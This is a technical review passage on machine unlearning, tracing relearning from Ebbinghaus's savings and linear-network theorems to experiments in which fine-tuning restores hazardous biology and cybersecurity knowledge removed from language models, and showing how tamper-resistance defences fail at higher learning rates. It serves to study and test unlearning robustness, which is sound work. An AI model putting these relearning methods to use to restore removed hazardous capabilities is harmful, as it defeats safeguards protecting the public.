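Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), wanted to measure what remains of a memory that a person can no longer recall. He memorised series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each one twice without a mistake. After a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he memorised them again to the same standard. His measure was the work he saved the second time, which psychologists call savings. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write it as

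savings = (L − Lₜ)/L,

where L is the time needed to learn the material at first and Lₜ is the time needed to relearn it after a delay t. After a day Ebbinghaus still saved about a third of the original work, and after a month about a fifth. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours on it, and got similar results.

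Murre and Chessa prove that savings do not depend on how well someone first learned the material, provided that memory strength grows in proportion to study time. If a share f of the original strength survives the delay, relearning has to supply only the missing 1 − f. That takes (1 − f) times as long as the first learning, so savings equal f. If learning speeds up or slows down, this no longer holds, and savings of different sizes become hard to compare. Neural networks rarely learn at a constant rate, so savings of 40% in one model and 20% in another do not mean that the first kept twice as much.

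Ebbinghaus also practised for a long time before he began, because people get better at memorising any syllables the more they do it, and that improvement would have looked like savings. Relearning tests on networks need a similar precaution, such as Hetherington and Seidenberg's comparison of relearned sums with new ones.

### Items that nobody practised

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that retraining a network on some old associations can also improve its performance on the others. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 100 random associations, each pairing one list of ten zeros and ones with another. They then trained it on five new associations, which damaged the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in the retraining, performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as on the retrained 50. The result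 was much the same when they retrained the network on only ten of the original associations and tested the other 90.

Each association depends on many weights, so practising some of the associations pushes all the weights back towards their old values. Hinton and Plaut wanted to use this to restore old memories temporarily. They gave each connection a second, fast-changing weight that decayed towards zero, so that the newer memories would return once it faded. Their analysis applies equally to a network with only ordinary weights.

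They also calculated how much unpractised associations should improve in a network without hidden neurons after random noise is added to its weights. If each input value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then at the start of retraining on 50 of 100 associations, an unpractised association improves about 94% as much as a practised one. The figure is this high because two random lists of zeros and ones have many ones in common. If the input values are equally likely to be positive or negative, the inputs are almost orthogonal in a large network, and practising one association does little for any other. It does nothing if the inputs are exactly orthogonal.

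Practice on unrelated material can have a similar effect. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, used a network of the same design and damaged its knowledge of 100 associations, either by teaching it five new ones or by adding random noise to the weights. They then trained it on another five that it had never seen. After one round of this training, the network's performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs where the damage came from learning new associations, and in 248 of 380 where it came from noise.

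Harvey and Stone explain this with geometry. Forgetting moves the weights to a point on a sphere centered on their original values. In a space with many dimensions, a straight path from a random point on the sphere to an unrelated target almost always starts by going inside the sphere, which brings the weights closer to their original values. In the experiments, most runs damaged by random noise were better than before at every stage of the 50 rounds, but fewer than half of those damaged by interference from new learning were better beyond the fifth round. Harvey and Stone did not report how much the runs improved. Even so, a model that gets slightly better at removed material after fine-tuning may not have learned anything about it from the new text.

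Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, distinguished recovery, which depends on having learned the items before, from generalisation, which would also help a network that had never seen them. In networks with hidden neurons, they found recovery without any generalisation, and the amount of recovery correlated with how far the weights moved back towards the values they had after the original learning. They did not find this in networks without hidden neurons.

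### Stone and Jupp's theorem

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) proved that, under certain conditions, recovery without generalisation also occurs in a network without hidden neurons. The network has a list w of n weights and outputs w · x for an input x. It first learns two sets of random items perfectly, which is possible if there are no more items than weights. The paper models forgetting as random noise added to the weights, equally likely to point in any direction. The network then relearns the n₂ items of one set and is tested on the other.

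Let v be the change that forgetting made to the weights. The error on an item with input x is then x · v. Gradient descent on the relearned set can move the weights only along the inputs in that set, or along weighted sums of them. So split v into a part p that lies in the span of those inputs and a part q at right angles to all of them. Relearning removes p completely and cannot touch q. The error on an unpractised item therefore changes from x · p + x · q to x · q, and its square falls by

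(x · p)² + 2(x · p)(x · q).

The first term is never negative. The second is positive if p and q push the output for x in the same direction and negative if they push it in opposite directions. With random noise, both cases are equally likely, so the second term averages zero and the expected change is an improvement.

The size of the improvement follows from counting dimensions. The relearned inputs span n₂ of the n dimensions, so p contains on average a share n₂/n of the squared length of v. A random input is equally sensitive to every direction, so removing p lowers the expected squared error on an unpractised item by the same share:

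expected share recovered = n₂/n.

If the network has 100 weights and relearns 90 of 100 items, the squared error on each of the other ten falls by 90% on average. With 1,000 weights and the same items, it falls by only 9%, because the noise also disturbed 910 directions that the relearned items do not use. Recovery is therefore greatest when the network has no spare weights. Stone and Jupp simulated networks with 2 and 100 weights that relearned half of what they had known, and the error fell by about half on average in both.

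Stone and Jupp proved that relearning not only improves the unpractised item on average but is always more likely than not to improve it. For every noise vector p + q there is an equally likely mirror image, −p + q, and relearning takes both to q. The second term in the formula has opposite signs for the two, so their improvements add up to 2(x · p)², which cannot be negative. If the unpractised item gets worse in one case, it must therefore get better in the other by at least as much. With two weights and one item in each set, the probability of improvement is 0.68. It approaches 1 as the network grows, if the size of each set stays a fixed fraction of the number of weights.

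This recovery doesn't require the items to be related. If a network that has forgotten some French words improves on all of them after practising a few, the improvement might come from shared spelling patterns, which would also help a network that had never learned them. In Stone and Jupp's network, the right answers are random numbers, so learning one set gives no information about the other. They also proved that learning new random items brings back less, on average, than relearning old ones. The new items also remove some of the noise, but they replace it with values unrelated to the old answers.

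Evidence from people is mixed. In an earlier study by Stone and two colleagues, volunteers learned a scrambled keyboard layout. After a period of forgetting, relearning some of the letter positions improved their memory of the rest. Other studies have not found this effect, and showing people part of a list they once learned can make the rest harder to recall.

### When forgetting shrinks the weights

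A year later, the same researchers got the opposite result by changing one assumption about forgetting. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), forgetting multiplies every weight by the same number r, such as 0.5, instead of adding noise. Relearning one set then makes performance on the other worse on average. In simulations with 100 weights and 50 items in each set, the squared error on an unpractised item rose by about (1 − r)².

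Suppose the correct outputs have an average square of 1 and every weight shrinks to half its value. Each output is then half what it should be, so the average squared error is 0.25. Relearning 50 items brings their errors to zero but raises the average squared error on the other 50 to about 0.5.

Before forgetting, the output for an unpractised item was the sum of two contributions, one from the part of the weights in the span of the set that the network will later relearn, and one from the rest of the weights. The first part depends only on the answers in that set, so its effect on other items is arbitrary, and the second part had to correct for it to produce the right total. Shrinking reduces both contributions in proportion, so they stay balanced. Relearning restores the arbitrary contribution to full strength while the correction is still too small. In the formula, x · p and x · q now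 tend to have opposite signs, and on average the second term is negative and twice as large as the first.

In the extreme case, r is zero and the network has never learned anything. When such a network learns one set, its expected error on the other rises, which confirms that the recovery in the 2007 theorem does not come from generalisation.

### Deliberate removal

Neither theorem applies directly to unlearning, because unlearning moves the weights in a chosen direction, but the formula still does. In the earlier two-weight example, a = (1, 0) is the input to forget, b = (0.6, 0.8) is the input to keep, and their overlap is 0.6. The direct step, (1, 0), makes the output for a wrong by 1 and the output for b wrong by 0.6.

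Suppose someone now retrains the model on b alone. Retraining removes the part of the change that lies along b, which is p = 0.6b = (0.36, 0.48). This leaves q = (0.64, −0.48), so the output for a is still wrong by 0.64. The squared error on a has fallen from 1 to 0.41, a 59% reduction without any training on a. With random noise, the expected reduction at this overlap would be 36%. The direct step gives a larger recovery because p and q both push the output for a in the same direction, which makes the second term of the formula positive.

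If the overlap between a and b is zero, retraining on b does not change the output for a. Retraining on b also does not change the weights after the step that avoided b, (1, −0.75), because that step left the output for b correct, so the error on b and its gradient are both zero.

Relearning b restores much more of a if b was also in the forget set. If the developer made the outputs for a and b wrong by the same amount in the same direction, relearning b multiplies the error on a by 1 − m, where m is the overlap.

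| Overlap between a and b | Squared error on a removed by training on b, after random noise (expected) | After a direct step that targeted only a | After equal errors on a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 59% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 96% | 99% |

Small overlaps add up when the forget set is large. If every pair of forgotten items has an overlap of m and the removal made all their outputs wrong by the same amount, relearning k of them multiplies the error on each of the others by

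(1 − m)/(1 + (k − 1)m).

With an overlap of only 0.1, relearning ten items removes 78% of the squared error on every other forgotten item, whether there are 20 others or 2,000. This percentage does not depend on the number of weights. With random noise and random items, however, relearning ten items would have almost no effect on the others in a large network.

An unlearning step that avoids b can still be undone by training on other inputs. The third input in the example was c = (0, 1), and the step (1, −0.75) made its output wrong by 0.75. Training on b and c together restores a completely, because only the original weights give the right output for both. Here the relearned items span all the dimensions (n₂ = n).

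Retraining can also deepen the forgetting. If the developer takes the step (1, −1), the output for a is wrong by 1 and the output for b is wrong by −0.2. Repairing b then moves the weights further from the values that give the correct output for a, and the squared error on a rises from 1 to 1.25. The drawback is that the developer's step slightly damages b.

In a linear model, retraining on retained items can bring back a forgotten one only if the removal damaged at least one of the items used for retraining. If the model's outputs for those items are all still correct, there are no errors for training to correct. Sondej and Yang proposed the same connection for language models. Even when retraining on retained items does not bring back the forgotten item in a linear model, training on the forgotten item itself restores its output after any of these removal steps.

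### Facts that share an entity

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, tested a similar account in knowledge-graph embeddings, where the numbers that two facts share are easy to trace. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). An embedding gives each entity and relation its own vector. TransE, the simplest system they used, treats a fact as plausible if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. Each fact therefore depends on three vectors, and all facts about Paris share the vector for Paris.

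They removed a tenth of the training facts with several unlearning methods, then continued training on other true facts, as a company might do when its graph grows, without including any of the removed ones. They measured knowledge by mean reciprocal rank. A fact scores 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and the measure is the average score.

Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even a model that never saw the removed facts will get better at predicting them as it trains. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave the same further training to a model retrained without the removed facts, and counted only how much more the unlearned model improved. The table shows one run on a graph of 14,541 entities. GraphDPO and ZeroFisher are existing unlearning methods, and KAU is the method they propose.

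| Model | Score on removed facts after unlearning | Rise during further training |
|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.2292 | 0.0875 |
| ZeroFisher | 0.2527 | 0.0632 |
| KAU | 0.2265 | 0.0580 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.2240 | 0.0381 |

Before further training, GraphDPO looked almost as good as retraining. With further training, the retrained model improved by nearly half as much as the GraphDPO model, so a test without the retrained model for comparison would have greatly overstated the traces.

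To find out where the recovery took place, Fazel and colleagues copied one group of vectors at a time from the model after further training into the version from before that training. The vectors of entities that appear in removed facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise in every model, while the relations' vectors contributed very little. An unlearning method removes a fact by moving the vectors of its two entities, which also damages other facts about them. Further training repairs those other facts by moving the vectors back, which also restores the removed fact. Even when all the facts used in further training were new to the model, GraphDPO showed 68% as much excess recovery as under the standard mixture.

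KAU tries to predict this repair before it happens. It uses the tangent kernel, a table of the inner products between the gradients of different facts' scores. In a simplified linear version of the account, suppose that further training affects some direction in the space of weights with strength λ. The share of the unlearning change that survives in that direction is

σ/(λ + σ),

where σ is larger for shorter training. Directions that the training facts do not use have λ = 0, and the change survives there in full. In the two-weight example the direction of b has λ = 1. Very long training on b corresponds to σ near zero and removes everything along b, which gives the 59% recovery. Shorter training with σ = 1 removes half of it, and the squared error on a falls by 33%.

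KAU chooses a change that should keep the erased facts forgotten after this repair. On the same graph with TransE, at each method's worst settings, the excess recovery was 38% of the knowledge originally erased for KAU, 76% for GraphDPO and 129% for ZeroFisher. In a separate comparison at similar depths of forgetting, the excess recovery was 0.0250 with plain removal. Keeping the change at right angles to the retained facts' gradients, as in the step that avoided b, reduced this to 0.0158, and KAU reduced it to 0.0111. Avoiding the known facts therefore reduced the excess but did not eliminate it, partly because the further training included facts that the developer did not have.

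### Predictions for language models

The 2007 theorem by itself predicts almost no recovery in a large language model. Even if every token in fifty 2,000-token documents counted as a separate relearned item, the 100,000 items would undo only about 1/80,000 of the error caused by random noise in a model with eight billion weights. Yet in the TRIAGE experiments, fine-tuning on 50 documents raised the accuracy of an RMU model by 27 percentage points. Some of that gain may be new learning. Any recovery of old knowledge on this scale must come from gradients that overlap far more than random ones, and from a removal that pushed many answers in the same direction.

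The linear account makes more specific predictions if the overlap between gradients takes the place of the overlap between inputs:

- Training on part of the forget set should restore the rest faster than training on adjacent text, because the removal pushed all the forgotten answers the same way.
- Training on adjacent text should restore more than training on generic text, and most of all where the removal damaged the adjacent text.
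- A removal that avoids the gradients of some retained text should withstand further training on that text, but perhaps not on other text from the same field.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) predict that an edit to a single weight should survive training on retained text if that text barely activates the weight's input. Their method deletes such weights, and its effect on a 14-billion-parameter model persisted after retraining on retained text. However, the model scored 67% on MMLU, compared with 78% for a model treated with RMU. They note that the argument weakens when someone trains on the forgotten text, because that text activates those inputs again.

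Several assumptions behind these predictions fail in language models. The linear model can fit every retained item perfectly, so training on undamaged items doesn't change its weights, whereas a language model never predicts real text perfectly, so further training on undamaged text still changes its weights. The predictions are also about squared error rather than accuracy. A model's error on a fact may fall by 59% without correcting its answer, or a much smaller drop may be enough to correct it.

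The order of the original training may matter too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that if two linear models with more weights than training examples are trained on the same datasets in different orders, their predictions can diverge exponentially when both undergo the same gradient ascent. Each step of gradient ascent on squared error multiplies the error by a factor greater than one, so small initial differences grow quickly. If two developers apply the same removal to models with the same knowledge, later training could therefore have more to undo in one model than in the other.

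Predictions from gradients also become less accurate as training moves the weights. Even in knowledge-graph embeddings, where each score depends on three vectors, KAU's forecasts of how much each removed fact would recover had a correlation of only 0.53 with the actual recovery. The model's plausibility scores rose by an average of 0.459 for the 20% of facts with the highest forecasts and 0.003 for the 20% with the lowest. But the average forecast was a change of −0.009, while the actual average was a recovery of 0.159.

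## Relearning tests on language models

Most unlearned language models regain much of the removed knowledge after a little further training, and some regain it from text that never mentions it. If the training text has nothing to do with the removed knowledge, recovery means the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights. Recovery is weaker evidence of this when the text states the removed facts, because a model that never knew them would learn them too.

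| Further training on | A recovery is evidence of | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten items themselves | A trace, if a model that never knew them learns them more slowly | The text teaches the facts |
| Other items from the forget set | A trace of the items left out | One fact implies another |
| Related text | A trace, if the text neither states nor implies the facts | The text teaches the facts or their premises |
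| Retained data | A trace, and often damage that the training repaired | The retained facts imply the removed ones |
| Unrelated text | Suppression that ordinary training undoes | Better writing, or a return to guessing |

### Training on the forgotten items

Training on the forget set is the most direct test and the hardest to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, using invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Its performance suffered after a single pass through the forget set, but that alone does not indicate that unlearning left a trace.

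*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds the missing comparison with a reference model that was retrained without the forgotten data and then given the same further training. Models that had unlearned the TOFU authors through gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation (NPO) quickly regained the answers. Models treated with DareU, a new method, regained them more slowly, but the reference model was slower still to learn them, so DareU also left a trace.

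In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues measured the gap in a Llama model with one billion weights. The table gives extraction strength, where a higher score means the model can complete more of an answer unaided.

| Model | After unlearning | After training on retained data | After training on forgotten items | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
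| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |

The retrained reference never rose above 0.081, so this much training taught very little to a model that had not seen the authors before. Nearly all of the RMU model's rise from 0.105 to 0.742 must therefore come from traces that unlearning left behind. In a model with three billion weights, RMU scored 0.054 after unlearning, slightly below the reference's 0.064, so an evaluator might have called the removal complete. Training on both kinds of data then raised RMU to 0.755 and the reference to only 0.082.

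### Training on other items from the forget set

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test in which new learning cannot easily explain a recovery. They split the forget set into two groups of facts that reveal almost nothing about each other. They made a model unlearn both, trained it again on one, and tested it on the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading methods of the time had recovery rates of over 88% in that study.

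Xiao and colleagues used the same design with WMDP's cybersecurity questions, training on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 57.6% of the test questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and the further training raised it to 54.6%, recovering about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy.

Retraining a model on one removed subject can also restore another. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used a variant of RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, which lowered its biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Training on a handful of cybersecurity texts from the forget set then raised the biology score to 58.1%. Those texts can hardly have taught the model biology, so the training must have undone something that blocked both subjects. The effect was weaker in the other direction, with biology texts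 raising the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, removed facts about celebrities from a three-billion-parameter Llama model until it answered none of the test questions correctly. They then retrained it on a tenth of the forget set. Accuracy on the rest rose to 68% when the facts had been removed with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 18% with NPO. The benchmark's chance level is 33%, so a model can rise from zero to about a third without regaining any facts. By that standard, gradient ascent and RMU left clear traces, but the NPO result is not evidence of any.

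### Training on related text

Hu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then reproduced the passage. The paper introducing BLUR, a later benchmark, sorted training texts by how closely they matched the removed subject and concluded that closer texts restored more of what a model had unlearned.

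Yoon and colleagues think this conclusion may come from how BLUR compared the texts. The sets differed in size, and each model made one pass through its set, so some models trained for more steps than others. Scores also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about Harry.

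The filler result is less surprising given that the score was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two answers share in the same order. A damaged model that starts to write ordinary sentences again will share more words with the original model's answers, whether or not it gets the facts right. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgments of 360 answers and found poor agreement. Taking the highest of many fluctuating scores also inflates the result for every text, including filler.

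Another experiment by Yoon and colleagues avoids this problem by counting an answer as recovered only if it contains an author's full name. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested it on questions such as which author was born in a certain city on a certain date. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors. A second set contained questions asking for the names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

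With all three unlearning methods tested, name questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than other questions about the forgotten authors did. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions about different authors brought the forgotten names back within a few steps, while the other questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though they contained the names being tested. Other people's names give no clue to the forgotten ones, so this recovery is strong evidence of a trace. An evaluator who trains only on text about the removed subject can therefore miss a recovery that training on another subject would reveal.

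With hazardous knowledge, though, Dang and colleagues found that a small number of ordinary texts from the same field, biology or cybersecurity, completely restored what had been removed. These texts may state a few of the facts needed to answer the test questions, but so few texts could not cover them all.

### Training on retained data

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that training image classifiers on the retain set alone could bring back the forgotten examples. Developers might do this by accident, since they routinely continue training on approved data.

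The same thing happens in language models. In Chen and colleagues' one-billion-weight model, training on retained data after gradient ascent restored more of the forgotten material than training on the forgotten items did, with extraction strengths of 0.284 and 0.153. Gradient ascent had also damaged much of the model's other knowledge, leaving it with a general utility score of 0.199, compared with 0.596 for the retrained reference. Training on retained data raised this score to 0.598, while training on the forgotten items raised it only to 0.359. This fits the linear account, in which repairing damage to retained items moves the weights back towards values that also restore the forgotten ones.

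In the three-billion-weight model too, training on retained data generally raised extraction strength more when unlearning had damaged the model. RMU and NPO left utility at the reference's level, and retained data then raised extraction strength no higher than 0.123. Gradient ascent and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, both damaged the model. Retained data then raised extraction strength to 0.331 and 0.380. The exception is RMU in the smaller model, where utility was nearly intact at 0.561 but retained data still raised extraction strength to 0.412. Utility is an average over many questions, so it may have missed the relevant damage.

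### Training on unrelated text

Łucki and colleagues (2024) attacked models that had unlearned the WMDP material, in some cases by training them on unrelated tasks. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as ordinary safety training and that both mostly hid the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger also found that training on subjects such as chemistry could restore business knowledge that had been removed.

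More recent experiments have had conflicting results. Dang and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text and recovered nothing. Singh and colleagues recovered a great deal from some models and almost nothing from others. They used 100 questions about five little-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They counted a question as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of it, with and without other questions in the prompt. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B answered 76% of the questions by this standard.

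| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated text | After training on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Training towards a refusal with a standard loss | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Grouping the results by unlearning method removes much of the disagreement. Training on unrelated text restored only two points after RMU, and Dang and colleagues used a closely related method. Another likely cause of their result is that the Wikipedia collection they trained on had also served as the retain set. The unlearning had preserved the model's behaviour on that text, so training on it had little damage to repair.

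Damage to the rest of the model also seems to affect relearning. Yang and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The Llama models' accuracy on the forgotten facts ended at or below the 33% expected from guessing, whatever the unlearning method. But a Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from zero to 64%, compared with 79% before unlearning. Gradient ascent had also cut that model's accuracy on retained facts from 75% to 36%. The instruction training probably repaired much of this damage and restored the forgotten facts along with it.

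### Why the knowledge comes back

Yang and colleagues argue that unlearning often blocks knowledge without removing it. For each neuron, they multiply its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability increases with that activation. The neuron supports the answer if the product is positive and opposes it if the product is negative. Erasing a fact should reduce the support for it, but with most methods, opposition grew by more than support fell.

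To test the idea, they modified gradient difference by adding a penalty on growing opposition. After training on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy on the rest of the set was 15% with the penalty and 48% without it. This is better evidence than the neuron measurements alone, because the product used in those measurements estimates only the effect of a small change in activation.

Xiao and colleagues look instead at directions in a layer's activations, ordered by how much the activations for forget-set text vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and further training often reverses more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor directions survive better. In a simplified model, the share of a change that training reverses is

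1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a positive constant. If training reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula, a hundred times as much training would undo the second change too. Xiao and colleagues argue that it would not in practice, because different texts push in conflicting ways along minor directions.

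Their experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They applied two unlearning methods to minor directions, with and without CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique for leaving shared concepts alone. One method, MLP Breaking, makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones. The table gives accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity facts after the further training. The original model scored 57.6%.

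| | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| Acting on minor directions | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| With CIR, acting on minor directions | 43.3% | 31.6% |

Acting on minor directions had little effect without CIR. With the best combination, relearning restored only 5.7 points of accuracy, and the MMLU score fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the important factor is the form of the sentences. They measure the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1. The name questions about other authors had a similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, against 0.23 for the other questions about the forgotten authors. Texts of the same form also produced similar activations and gradients,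 so training on them changed the weights much as training on the forgotten questions would have. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set into varied forms before unlearning, relearning recovered less of the forgotten material.

This may be the same weakness that Xiao and colleagues describe. They include the average activation among the dominant directions, and a sentence pattern shared by every forgotten question would contribute to that average. A removal that relies on the pattern would be easy to learn and just as easy to reverse.

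To find out what remains in the activations before any recovery, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on each layer's activations, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. This is a kind of relearning test in which only the last step of the model is trained. The decoders recovered answers from models that no longer gave them, including models treated with RMU, which had seemed secure when researchers used simpler linear probes.

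Their theorem on how a model's last step can hide information also bounds how much information reaches the output. Suppose a removed fact shifts the activations along some direction, and let V be the variance of those shifts. If ε measures how strongly the last step responds to that direction, the output contains at most ε²V of information about the fact. The lower bound on the information in the activations does not depend on ε.

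These explanations are compatible. The decoders show that the answer is still in the model, the neuron measurements suggest how the model keeps it out of the output, and the other two accounts predict which texts will undo the block. A shared block would also explain how cybersecurity texts could restore biology knowledge. If unlearning had erased each fact separately, we would have no reason to expect the facts to return together.

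### How durable are the durable methods?

Singh and colleagues describe their method, JensUn, as producing "almost irreversible" forgetting. It trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions from the forget set, and it measures the distance from that reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. This makes the first steps gentle. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of q, the size of the gradient at the output is

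q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q),

compared with 2(1 − q) for the standard loss. At q = 0.001, these are about 0.007 and 2. The standard loss changes the model abruptly before the retained data can counteract it, whereas JensUn can train for longer without ruining the model.

Longer unlearning made the answers harder to recover. After 200 steps, JensUn had removed every answer, but training on retained data brought back 23% of them. After 400 steps, the same training brought back only 3%. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten questions for two of the five historical subjects. Accuracy on the other three subjects was 5% after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000.

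The 15% is far below the original 76%, but it suggests that some of the knowledge was still there. Comparison with a retrained reference model would show how much of the 15% comes from lucky answers, which are more likely when one correct answer among many paraphrases is enough. JensUn also trains the model to give a fixed refusal, which is a form of suppression, so its resistance to further training does not establish that the answers are gone from the activations.

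Forget-retain pruning (FRP), a method from Chen and colleagues, deletes large weights whose inputs are much more active on forgotten text than on retained text. On TOFU, the strongest version lowered the one-billion-weight model's utility to 0.384, and training on forgotten and retained items together then raised extraction strength only from 0.055 to 0.104. A milder version kept utility at 0.494, but the same training raised extraction strength from 0.099 to 0.201.

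FRP also removed a good deal of ordinary knowledge when it was used to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, lowering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's MMLU score from 0.788 to 0.668. The model's score on the hazardous knowledge fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained data left it at 41.7%. With RMU, the same training raised the score from 47.9% to 55.2%. The pruned model still kept part of the hazardous knowledge, since 41.7% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

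Chen and colleagues also use the idea behind FRP to predict a removal's durability without further training. Their forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) measures how closely the squared weight changes match the weights that matter most for forgotten text, then subtracts the same measure for retained text. Siddiqui and colleagues had proposed that a removal lasts longer if it moves the weights farther from their original values. Across 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without Chen and colleagues' own pruned models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

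The distance the weights move doesn't work as a measure because random noise can move them a long way without removing anything in particular. FRAG is better at separating selective edits from diffuse ones than at ranking the diffuse methods, which all scored near zero, so it would help little in choosing between RMU and NPO.

Several recent methods slow recovery at a lower cost:

- Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, edit only the parts of a model that most affect a capability. Their method lowered an eight-billion-weight Qwen model's average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of its general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent. It consistently slowed relearning, but strong further training still restored part of the capability.
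- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence to NPO. After training on the largest sample of forgotten material in the test, Zephyr-7B answered 36% of the hazardous biology questions with the defence and 63% without it.
- Reisizadeh and colleagues train a model against decoders that try to read the removed knowledge from its activations. After further training on a small part of a forget set of news articles, the model recalled 61% less of the exact wording than a model with an earlier defence, but only 19% less of the factual content.

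A model can resist one method of recovering forgotten knowledge but not another. Training one of Dang and colleagues' Zephyr models on a few of the forgotten biology texts left its biology score at 25.3%, suggesting that the knowledge was gone. An attack that altered the model's internals without further training raised the score to 62.8%, close to the original 63.9%. Training on the texts had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the relearning test may have failed to recover the knowledge because it harmed the model. Severe damage from unlearning itself can also prevent recovery and let a model pass the test, as Ataee and Triantafillou found with collapsed models.

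The settings of the further training matter just as much. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. Every defence failed at some rate, with accuracy on hazardous biology rising above 60%. The clearest case was TAR, a defence against tampering, whose score rose only from 29% to 31% at the lowest rate, which looks like durable removal, but passed 60% at each of the four higher rates. Even a model that had never trained on the filtered-out texts passed 60% at the highest rate.

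The original Llama model scored only 48% before the same training and also passed 60% after it, so the texts taught it something new. Reaching 60% therefore does not mean that an unlearned model recovered all its old knowledge. The source of the knowledge doesn't matter to a developer worried about misuse, but in a study of traces, the speed of learning is more informative than the final accuracy. At the second-lowest learning rate, the RMU model needed about a third more training than the original model to reach 60%, and TAR needed about four times as much.

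Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that removes no knowledge. It changes some of the weights so that the model gives almost the same outputs but collapses if trained further. When the change was large enough, this stopped relearning at every learning rate they tried. They then proved that a skilled attacker who accepts a larger model can undo this defence and a broad class of others that work by slowing training. A defence of this kind may prevent accidental relearning by ordinary users, but it leaves the knowledge intact for anyone able to reverse it.

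## Comparing unlearned models with models that never learned

An unlearned model that regains the removed knowledge after further training may have kept a trace of it or simply learned it again. To tell which, an evaluator can give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Researchers usually make such a model by filtering the relevant text out of its training data. These models generally take much longer to learn the material than unlearned models take to relearn it, so new learning cannot explain most of the quick recoveries. But the speed of relearning depends on more than what a model knows, and keeping knowledge out from the start also has drawbacks.

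### The training a newcomer would need

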